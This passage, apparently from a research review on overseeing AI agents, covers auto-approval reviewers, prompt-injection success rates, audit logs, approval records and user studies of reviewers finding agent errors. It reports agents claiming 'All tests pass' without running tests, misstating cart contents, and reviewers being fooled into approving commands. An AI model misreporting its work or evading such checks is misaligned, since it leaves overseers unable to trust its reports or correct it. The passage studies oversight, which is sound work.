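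| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of boundary requests |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |

The error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer. OpenAI's 0.9% also measures how often the reviewer disagreed with users' approvals. If those users were approving by habit, the reviewer's agreement with them shows that it seldom interrupts work, but not that its decisions are right.

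Auto-review can read tool outputs, which helps it where auto mode is weakest. It could check whether "job abc123" had appeared in a list, and it can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. But the outputs it reads may contain an attacker's instructions. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% without it, so Auto-review seems to have stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

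A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve high-risk actions when the user has authorised them clearly enough. Auto-review, like auto mode, therefore has to judge both what is dangerous and what the user has consented to. Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that people and automated attackers could mislead auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

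### When is an extra check worth the interruption?

Neither product calculates whether a question is worth the time it takes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) offer a way to do this in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring pattern. A person checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, she finds the first faulty step and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the work from there. Their model chooses when to ask for confirmation to minimize the average time the whole task takes.

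Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(m) · [D(i+1…m) + F(m) + R(m…j) + V(m−1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j, and:

- C(j) is the time to confirm the state after step j;
- P(i, j) is the probability that steps i+1 to j are all correct, found by multiplying their separate probabilities;
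- Q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m;
- D is the time to inspect each step up to the mistake, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo the work from step m to step j;
- V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step if the later checks are in the best places.

The software starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step.

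A simplified example shows the trade-off. An agent takes eight steps and makes at most one mistake. Each step takes 20 seconds to redo. The user needs 10 seconds for each confirmation and 3 seconds per step to look for a mistake. The time to explain a correction is left out because it is the same either way. Should the harness add a check after step 4, or keep only the one at the end?

| First mistake | Time saved by the extra check | Probability if each step is 87.5% reliable | Probability if each step is 99% reliable |
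|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–4 | 70 seconds | 41% | 4% |
| Steps 5–8 | 2 seconds | 24% | 4% |
| None | −10 seconds | 34% | 92% |

If the mistake comes in the first half, the extra check saves the agent from redoing the last four steps. On average, the check saves 26 seconds with the less reliable agent and adds 6 seconds with the more reliable one. It saves time on average only when the agent's success rate is below about 97% per step, so this method will require fewer checks as agents make fewer mistakes.

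Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents at shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The intermediate checks shortened the average task from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early mistakes. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the most recent steps. Six of the seven runs each person supervised contained a mistake, which favours extra checks.

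The overseer still has to know what to look at. The most common error in the first study was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. For example, a list entry read "click July 4th" beside a screenshot with July 9th selected, so someone who checked only the list would confirm the wrong date. People also underestimated how often agents failed at tasks that people find easy, such as filling a shopping cart, and wanted fewer checks on those tasks than the error rate justified.

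The model works poorly for irreversible actions, because time is the only loss it includes and its checks come after the agent has acted. If step 4 is a hard reset, a check afterward can only show that the edits are gone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

### What should a referred request add?

Some users already divide the work between the automatic check and themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, uses auto mode for most tasks but verifies each tool call himself when the agent works on production infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies keep control of messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, but their exceptions are sensible because mistakes in those areas also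 affect other people.

A person asked to approve an action needs to know why the harness stopped it. The Gusto engineer said one block "made sense and explained why", because the agent was drifting from his original request. If she saw only a label such as "high risk", she would know to worry, but she would need the names of the four edited files to see what she could lose.

The overseer also needs to know what the check could not determine. For auto mode, this is often whether the user has consented. She can usually answer this better than any classifier if the request includes the question: "You asked for a tidy repository. The check could not tell whether you meant to discard today's edits." The request should also make clear when the uncertainty is about a fact. If she knows that the check could not trace "job abc123", she can look up who owns the job before she allows the agent to cancel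 it.

The harness should take both statements directly from the check. Auto mode and Auto-review return the reason for a block to the agent, which may then ask the user for permission in its own words. An agent trying to finish the task could easily turn "this deletes work that may not be yours" into "I need approval to continue the clean-up". If the request follows several blocks, the overseer should also see the earlier attempts, because three different attempts to reach the same private file are much more worrying than the last one alone.

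Occasional questions can help when the person knows something the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by pairing an agent, Magentic-UI, with a language model that played the user and had read a human-written plan for each task. The agent completed 51.9% of the tasks with the simulated user, compared with 30.3% alone, although it asked for help in only 10% of them. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and sometimes supplied the final answer, so the questions account for only part of the gain. The test measured task success, not whether anyone stopped a harmful action.

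None of these studies compares referred requests with and without the two statements. Yan's experiment suggests that shortening the list of requests is not enough by itself. The overseer may be unable to answer the question either. If, for example, neither she nor the check can tell whether a command will delete customers' data, she should refuse the command or have the agent try it on a copy first.

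## What do an agent's log and report leave out?

After an agent finishes, its overseer may need to find a mistake, undo it or explain it to somebody else. Many people begin with the agent's own report because it is short and comes last. The log is much longer and more reliable, but it also leaves out some of what the overseer needs to know.

### How much of the work does a self-report mention?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plans, logs and self-reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. These sessions contain the 355,942 tool calls that the researchers searched for destructive commands. A language model split the written plans into intended steps and the self-reports into separate claims. To compare these with the tool calls, the researchers then sorted every step, claim and call into six types, such as reading,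 writing and executing a command.

Their first measure, omission, is the share of actions in the log that no claim in the self-report refers to. For a log L and a report R,

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|

where |L| is the number of actions in the log. The average was 0.906, so self-reports referred to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions omits at least 93% of them. If only three of the claims match an action, the report omits 56 of the 59, or 94.9%, which is also the median in the study. A report would need at least 30 claims to cover half the actions.

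Reports therefore have to leave some actions out. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. The formula also gives every action equal weight. "I updated all twelve test files" is informative but counts as one action, and most users don't care which files the agent opened while exploring. After a hard reset, "The repository is clean and all tests pass" is a bad report because it omits the reset, and listing the other 58 actions would hardly improve it.

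Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, with instructions not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken. The researchers compared this list with the log using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both missing and invented actions:

F1 = 2 × (actions in both) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

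The average was 0.202. This score also depends heavily on session length. In a session with 59 actions, a model that correctly listed one action for each of four claims would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. A developer who knows how agents work could fill in more, but only by guessing.

Nearly all reports are thin, so a thin report is not a useful warning sign. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Recoverability was the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

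### Do reports describe the plan or the work?

The study measures how far an agent departed from its plan P with

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit the code and run the tests. If it reads the file and edits the code but never runs the tests, two of the three planned steps appear in the log, and divergence is 1/3. The median divergence among the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan was also 1/3. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

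Abandoning a step is often sensible, since an agent learns about the code as it works. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed further from its plan. The problem for a reviewer is that the report may still describe the abandoned plan. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define a repair index:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The index is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. If the agent in the example reports that it edited the code and ran the tests, both claims appear in the plan but only the edit appears in the log, so the index is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

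The report resembled the plan more than the work in 38.7% of sessions, and the median index was zero. But the index rose with divergence from the plan (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that diverged most, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

Part of this rise is built into the formulas. When every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can't be positive. The further the log departs from the plan, the more room there is for a positive index. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. Calculating the index with reports shuffled between sessions would help show how much of the correlation remains apart from this effect. Until then, the finding that reports drift towards the plan is less certain than the finding that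 they are thin.

### "All tests pass"

One agent in the study reported "All tests pass," but the twelve actions in its session log were all file reads or text searches through the test files, so it never ran a test. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with `git status`. The researchers don't call these claims fabrications, because the agents may have believed them.

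The six types of action are too broad to catch such cases. A text search and a test run both fall under executing a command, so the measures could count a plan to run the tests as carried out when the agent only ran a text search.

About a third of the claims in self-reports describe an outcome, such as a fixed bug. Users most need to check these claims, but they can't always confirm them directly from a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the display mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified.

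The study can't show how often self-reports are false. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the rest. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. They found support in the log for 36 claims, whereas the model found support for 66. The researchers and the model agreed on 55 of the 99. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.185, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

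Because this validation failed, the model's figure for unsupported claims, 35.3%, can't be used as an estimate. The researchers regard it as a lower bound, since the model usually erred in the agent's favour. The hand-coded sample doesn't give a better estimate, because it covered only claims that the rules couldn't place. An unsupported claim may also be true, for instance if the tests passed in an earlier session. The omission figure, 90.6%, is still usable as a lower bound, because a lenient model links too many actions to claims and so probably understates omission.

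In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) checked whether anything in the log could count as a test of the code after the agent's last edit, without judging the agent's claims. In 45 sessions from one developer at Intel, they estimate that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any such check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after making edits, and 186 of these (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

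The researchers' first set of rules overstated the share of unchecked exchanges, at 42.1%, because it missed some of the ways agents check their work. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks, and agents more often ran the program they had changed or opened it in a browser. A reviewer who searched the log only for a test command would wrongly conclude that many changes had gone unchecked. A check doesn't prove that the code works, because it may have covered a different part of the code.

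### What can the log establish?

A complete log shows which tool calls ran, their order and arguments, and what each returned. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would show all 40 as done.

A log covers the session and not what happens afterwards, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. A change can pass every test and fail when customers use it the next day. Other questions remain open even about the session itself:

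| Question | What the log can show | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent act? | What it had read, and any reasoning the harness stored | Which of these led to the action |
| What else changed? | The command and its printed output | Changes made by a script the command started, or by another system |
| Who authorised the action? | The user's request, and perhaps a click | Whether the request or the click covered this action |
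| What evidence did the approver see? | That somebody approved | What was on the screen, and whether the person understood it |
| What did the agent ignore? | That a file it opened contained a warning | Whether the agent missed the warning or dismissed it |

Stored reasoning may not show why the agent acted, since it can be missing, abridged or unfaithful to how the agent made its decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A harness can easily record that an agent retrieved a file, but overseers usually have to rely on the agent's own account of how the file influenced it.

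In the invoice case, the log would show that the agent read a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and then copied the raw rows into `report.csv`. That order makes the note a likely cause of the copying. A reviewer could test this by rerunning the task without the note. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that an agent may choose different tool calls each time it runs the same task, so she would have to rerun it several times.

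### Can a reviewer trust the log?

The harness, not the agent, writes the log, and usually nobody else keeps a record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

A log can be accurate and still leave out things the agent tried to do. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps from such rejections. The rejected calls never ran, so the logs were accurate about what the agent did, but they omitted what it had tried to do. A log could omit repeated attempts to reach a private file in the same way. Such gaps don't seem to be typical. Of 365 unaltered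 logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as a safeguard. In a common design, the hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. This can reveal later changes, but it doesn't show whether the log was accurate when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit the model's reply from 14 logs and add an invented sentence to another 14. The hash chain check flagged none of the 28.

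Their remedy is to keep a second record, outside the harness, of the messages between harness and model, the programs that start and the files that change. A program then compares the two records. Using rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In another experiment, before the model saw the output of failing tests, the harness changed it to say that they had passed. An agent that then reported "All tests pass" would have been sincere. The outside record exposed all 11 of these cases because it had stored the test program's failure code.

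The experiment used five harnesses on tasks that took at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how well the method works on long sessions. For most companies, a harness that drops entries by accident is probably a bigger risk than one designed to mislead, but a second record would help with both.

### What does an approval entry prove?

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. In March, the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The server has no record of that permission. If its records are complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

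The click shows only that the chat interface recorded a confirmation under a particular user's account. According to a draft internet standard that Zhao cites, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Yet the draft's minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A firm could record all of those fields and still be unable to show what its employee approved.

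If the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, the auditor couldn't conclude that nobody gave permission, and Zhao would call the question undecidable. Proving the firm's claim is much harder than disproving it, because the auditor has to match every email sent in March to a permission. The agent's own log may omit an email, so the auditor also needs a list of sent emails from the mail system that every message passes through.

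Commercial products record approvals in some detail. Anthropic lists the fields for a permission decision: the time, its place in the sequence of events, the tool, the answer (yes or no), and whether that answer came from a setting, a script or the user. The last field also distinguishes a one-off approval from a permanent one, so a reviewer can tell whether the user considered this particular request. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a shared identifier links every event to the user message that triggered it.

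None of the listed fields records what the person saw. For the hard reset, the entry would show that the developer accepted a shell command at a certain time. It wouldn't show whether the request mentioned the four edited files, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the developer had ignored a warning or never received one. The harness could store a copy of each request as it appeared on the screen, but that still wouldn't show what the developer understood, which Zhao thinks no record can show.

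### Records for debugging and records for accountability

Developers usually design logs to find faults in the agent. Huo and colleagues recommend recording an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations because many failures don't show in the final result. An early misunderstanding may do no visible harm until dozens of steps later. Such a record can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of them irrelevant to any one failure.

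An agent's log may lack the information needed to hold someone to account for an action. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message but may not show which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, whether it contained private data, or who can retract it. They count a record as accountability evidence only if it connects the action to the authority behind it, the person responsible, and a procedure that lets others challenge the action and get a correction.

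One review of 63 research papers, technical documents and governance frameworks about agents recorded which functions each described clearly. Of these, 37 clearly described tool histories or similar traces. Only 6 made clear where a person or policy could stop an action before it took effect, 4 described a check independent of the agent, 2 explained how to repair the damage, and 1 explained how somebody could contest an action.

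These counts describe publications, and products may have safeguards that nobody has published. One researcher did the main coding, and the sample was not random. Most of the 63 documents were research papers, whose writers had little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17 showed the same pattern, with clear traces in 9 and a clear way to contest an action in 1.

People who need an agent's record often can't see it. In the invoice case, a developer might be able to use the agent's log to trace the leak to the vendor's note within minutes. But the supplier whose prices leaked has no access to the log and may not know that an agent sent the file. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that outsiders can quote, and creating separate views of the same record for users, auditors and affected people.

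Logging more events won't help if the log leaves out the connections between them. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes a company where one agent is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. If confidential information reached the traders, the agents' actions would together amount to a violation. To show this, the record would have to mark the documents as confidential and trace where their contents went. A log can also show when an action ran without showing whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can answer such questions from a plain log, but has not yet reported results.

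### What should a reviewable record contain?

Recent proposals agree on most of the fields a log needs. Shi and DiFranzo list the initiating request, the scope of permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data it touched, the time, any validation and any escalation to a person. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that work on compliance also lists the agent's identity and the person who authorised the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds links showing where data came from, and notes that these take the most resources to record and search.

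None of the three lists includes the approval request as the person saw it. With that added, along with a note of any known gaps, a minimum record might look like this:

| Field | For the hard reset |
|---|---|
| User's request and restrictions, word for word | "Tidy the repository" |
| Agent, model and harness, with versions | The versions running that afternoon |
| Exact action and arguments | `git reset --hard`, and the folder |
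| Data affected, and where it came from | The four edited files, listed by `git status` just before the reset |
| Rule or permission that applied | The rule that required approval for this command |
| Who approved, and how | The developer, with a new approval and not a remembered one |
| What the approver saw | The request as displayed |
| Result | Git's output and the state of the folder afterwards |
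| Later checks | Any tests that ran after the reset, and their results |
| Time of each event | Whether she edited a file between approval and reset |
| Known gaps | Effects the harness could not observe |

The harness has to record most of this as it happens. Nobody could fill in the fourth row for the hard reset afterwards. A harness should keep such a detailed record for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, but it doesn't need one each time an agent opens an ordinary project file.

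### How much privacy does a fuller record cost?

The fields most useful to a reviewer often contain secrets. In the raw logs of the 45 Intel sessions, Khan and K S found 1,326 entries, across 16 sessions, with text that resembled a password or access key. Not all of these were real secrets, but 208 closely matched the format of an access key. Nearly half of the 1,326 entries were tool arguments, which a reviewer needs to know exactly what the agent did. Most of the others were the agent's own messages, because agents repeat secrets they have been given.

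Vendors may leave such fields out to protect privacy. Niemi, in an article for the software company Elastic, explains that Claude Code sends usage records to a company's monitoring system only if the company turns this on, and that it hides prompts and tool arguments by default. With these hidden, a reviewer who relied on the monitoring system could see that a developer had approved a shell command, but not which command.

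Khan and K S built a prototype that records events such as an edit or a test, with coded file names, but stores no text from messages, commands or files. Its records took up a fifth of the space of the raw logs and contained none of their secrets. They can show that an agent edited a file after the last test, which is enough to question a claim that all tests pass, but they can't show whether an email contained supplier prices.

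An auditor could use a hash of the attachment to check that the file sent was the file approved, but resolving a dispute about what the file contained would require a saved copy. The harness could remove passwords and keys before it saves a log entry, since reviewers rarely need them, and keep attachments in a separate store that few people can open.

Detailed logs also expose the people who work with agents. They can show what an employee asked for, when she worked and which requests she approved without much thought. Shi and DiFranzo want organisations to state the purpose of each record, restrict who can read it, delete it after a set time, and preserve the relevant parts if a dispute begins. The time limit can't be too short, because a supplier may not discover for months that an auditor received its prices.

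## How well do people find errors when they review an agent's work?

A complete record of an agent's work helps only if reviewers find the mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype that browses the web for its user. It records every action in a trace, along with the agent's commentary, screenshots and a summary of each group of steps.

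The first study probably covers the same sessions as the earlier trial of Magentic-UI. Participants supervised three tasks at once: a pizza order, a recipe search and a ticket comparison to find how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result, including ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task.

The mistakes were small and looked plausible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. In the one failed pizza order, the agent reported putting three items in the cart when it held only two, and the participant read the report and believed it.

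Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were long-winded or repetitive. Several looked at the trace only if something in the final answer seemed odd, which wouldn't catch an estimated price that looked normal. One noticed that the agent had left the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also disagreed about what counts as an error. One saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

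### Showing the steps or checking the result

A shorter trace would be easier to read, but someone has to decide what to leave out. The second study tested three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots on which the researchers had highlighted the relevant parts. Participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time |
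|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short written account with linked phrases | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants were worst at catching wrong answers when they used the flowchart, the format most focused on the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical. Often the steps were reasonable, but the agent had carried one out incorrectly. In the aquarium example, a box labelled "find the youth price" would look the same whether the agent had found the price or estimated it, while a list of assumptions could include the estimate.

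However, each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer with the specification. During the study, the researchers decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgement on some tasks.

Leaving out the process also caused problems. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One said the specification left the context "torn apart". Seeing the steps in order is useful because a reviewer who finds an early mistake knows to distrust everything that depends on it. Participants ranked the full trace as the display they liked least but the best one for checking an answer.

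### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the two approaches in a new interface. It kept the full trace and added a checklist of requirements, marked as met, unknown or contradicted, with the agent's assumptions below. Clicking an item took the reviewer to the relevant lines and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from an agent running on GPT-5. They used the new interface for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four.

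The paper reports its results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. Its measure is Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the two averages, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results around their average), and J is a correction for small samples. For example, participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

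People found errors faster by a medium-sized margin, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero, and the effect covers only the cases in which people succeeded. Across all answers, they saved just 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy hardly changed. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The gain came from right answers, two of which participants mistakenly rejected with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

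The new interface made participants more confident when they missed an error, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the old interface. The effect is large (g = 0.85), but it is based on 11 misses with each interface, and the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

The checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared it by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it. Participants also tended to check what was easy. Nine of the 12 verified parts such as the arithmetic, and some then missed an error elsewhere. In the invoice case, a reviewer who added up the supplier totals would find them correct and might not notice that the attachment also contained the raw rows.

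Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

### Taking the reviewer back to the original page

A reviewer using a checklist still has to trust somebody's description of the evidence. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) link an agent's answer to the web pages behind it. They first went through 96 records of web agents at work. The agents took an average of 12 steps per task, but a reviewer needed only three to see how the agent had reached its answer. The other steps included loading home pages, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

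Their system works in three stages:

1. Software converts the log into a uniform list of steps. Each step records what the agent saw, its stated reasoning, its action and the page's address.
2. A language model reads the user's request, the agent's answer and this list. It selects the pages on which the answer depends, and the text or settings that matter on each page.
3. The interface reopens those pages live, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the selected parts in red.

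Suppose a student asks an agent for the cheapest apartment in Detroit. The agent sorts the listings by price but searches in Highland Park, a different city. An ordinary source link might open the website without the agent's search. HANSEL shows the page with "Highland Park" in the search box, where the reviewer can change it to Detroit.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a standard interface for another four. The standard interface had the agent's answer, links to its sources and the full trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct one. Their results resemble those of the specification interface:

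| | Specification interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers handled correctly, standard display | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
| Wrong answers handled correctly, new display | 13 of 24 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answers handled correctly, standard display | 22 of 24 | 25 of 28 |
| Right answers handled correctly, new display | 24 of 24 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time, standard and new | 233 and 221 seconds | 168 and 130 seconds (correct submissions only) |
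| Average confidence out of 7, standard and new | 4.17 and 4.60 | 4.82 and 6.05 |

Across the two studies, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the standard displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. Studies this small could easily miss a real improvement. The evidence that HANSEL saves time is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy, since the accuracy gain could well be chance (p = 0.29). HANSEL saved time partly because participants didn't have to repeat the agent's work. They finished without leaving the interface in half of the successful HANSEL trials, compared with only 2 of 42 with the standard interface.

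Zhang and colleagues noticed that participants used the evidence pages in two ways. Some started from the pages and checked the answer independently. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were correct. This second group made the same mistake as the people who trusted a reasonable flowchart, even though they had the original pages in front of them.

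Evidence pages also can't show a cheaper apartment on a site the agent never opened. Participants in the specification study had the same problem, and one said she could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. A display can still make some gaps obvious. In one record, an agent named the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum from what it called "domain knowledge", without consulting a web page. HANSEL would have no evidence page to show for that answer, so the reviewer would know she needed to look it up.

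### Where do reviews of code break down?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed each review step by step to find what the reviewer failed to do, which a count of missed errors doesn't show. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks, which a coding agent carried out. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained why. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it broke a stated requirement but still passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

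One task was to calculate how much each club member owed, given a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

Results were available for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and participants repaired the defect in 28 of them (39%). The table shows what happened to the 71 tasks at each main stage.

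| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the compulsory tests | 71 | In 6, the participant made no other check |
| Made an extra check | 65 | In 23, the checks were only general |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | In 5, it was the wrong risk |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant did not recognise it |
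| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 4, the participant did not manage to repair it |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | – |

Participants repaired the other two defects without going through all these stages, though the paper is inconsistent about how.

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so the amount of checking does little to predict whether a review will succeed. Of the 43 failures, 29 ended before the participant had checked anything specific to the task. People who produced evidence of the defect repaired it about three-quarters of the time. Most people therefore needed more help deciding what to test than running the test or understanding its result. The classification involves judgement. One researcher coded all the messages, and a second agreed with the coding on 75% of a sample.

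As a general check, reviewers commonly asked the agent whether its code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this may add no independent judgement, even though it looks like verification. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a refund rule could easily write tests with the same mistake. The agent's tests can still work as a check if the reviewer knows which cases they cover.

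The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants repaired the refund defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but they repaired the scheduling defect, which merged back-to-back classes in the same room, in only 1 of 12. Their average confidence was high for both, at 4.5 out of 5 for the refunds and 4.1 for the classes.

### Who catches a silent defect, and when?

Reviewers could not tell from their own confidence that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers who had repaired the defect were only slightly more confident than those who had not.

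Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Asking reviewers whether they had checked less carefully than usual would probably be more useful to an organisation than asking how sure they were.

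Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects, because the longer time includes the repair itself.

More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In the earlier experiment on prompt injection, technical expertise didn't help people notice an attack. Skill may help mainly when the fault is in something the reviewer already knows how to test, such as a refund rule.

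A visible failure may make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an invented citation from an AI "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, though, the effect seemed to fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This result is fragile because the second group had only six people. Overall, participants repaired about 40% of silent defects, whether or not they had just been through a visible failure in that round. The counts for the two groups also add up to one repair fewer than that rate implies, which matters when the total is 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

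Feedback on finished work may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done in a fuller evaluation. They repaired 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the right risk, and they recognised the defect more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback. One participant also said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", and people at work seldom have such a clear reason to be suspicious.

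### Passing tests as proof

Reviewing finished work is one of four ways developers supervise agents, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. Developers also configure the agent before giving it a task, plan the work with it, and watch it while it runs.

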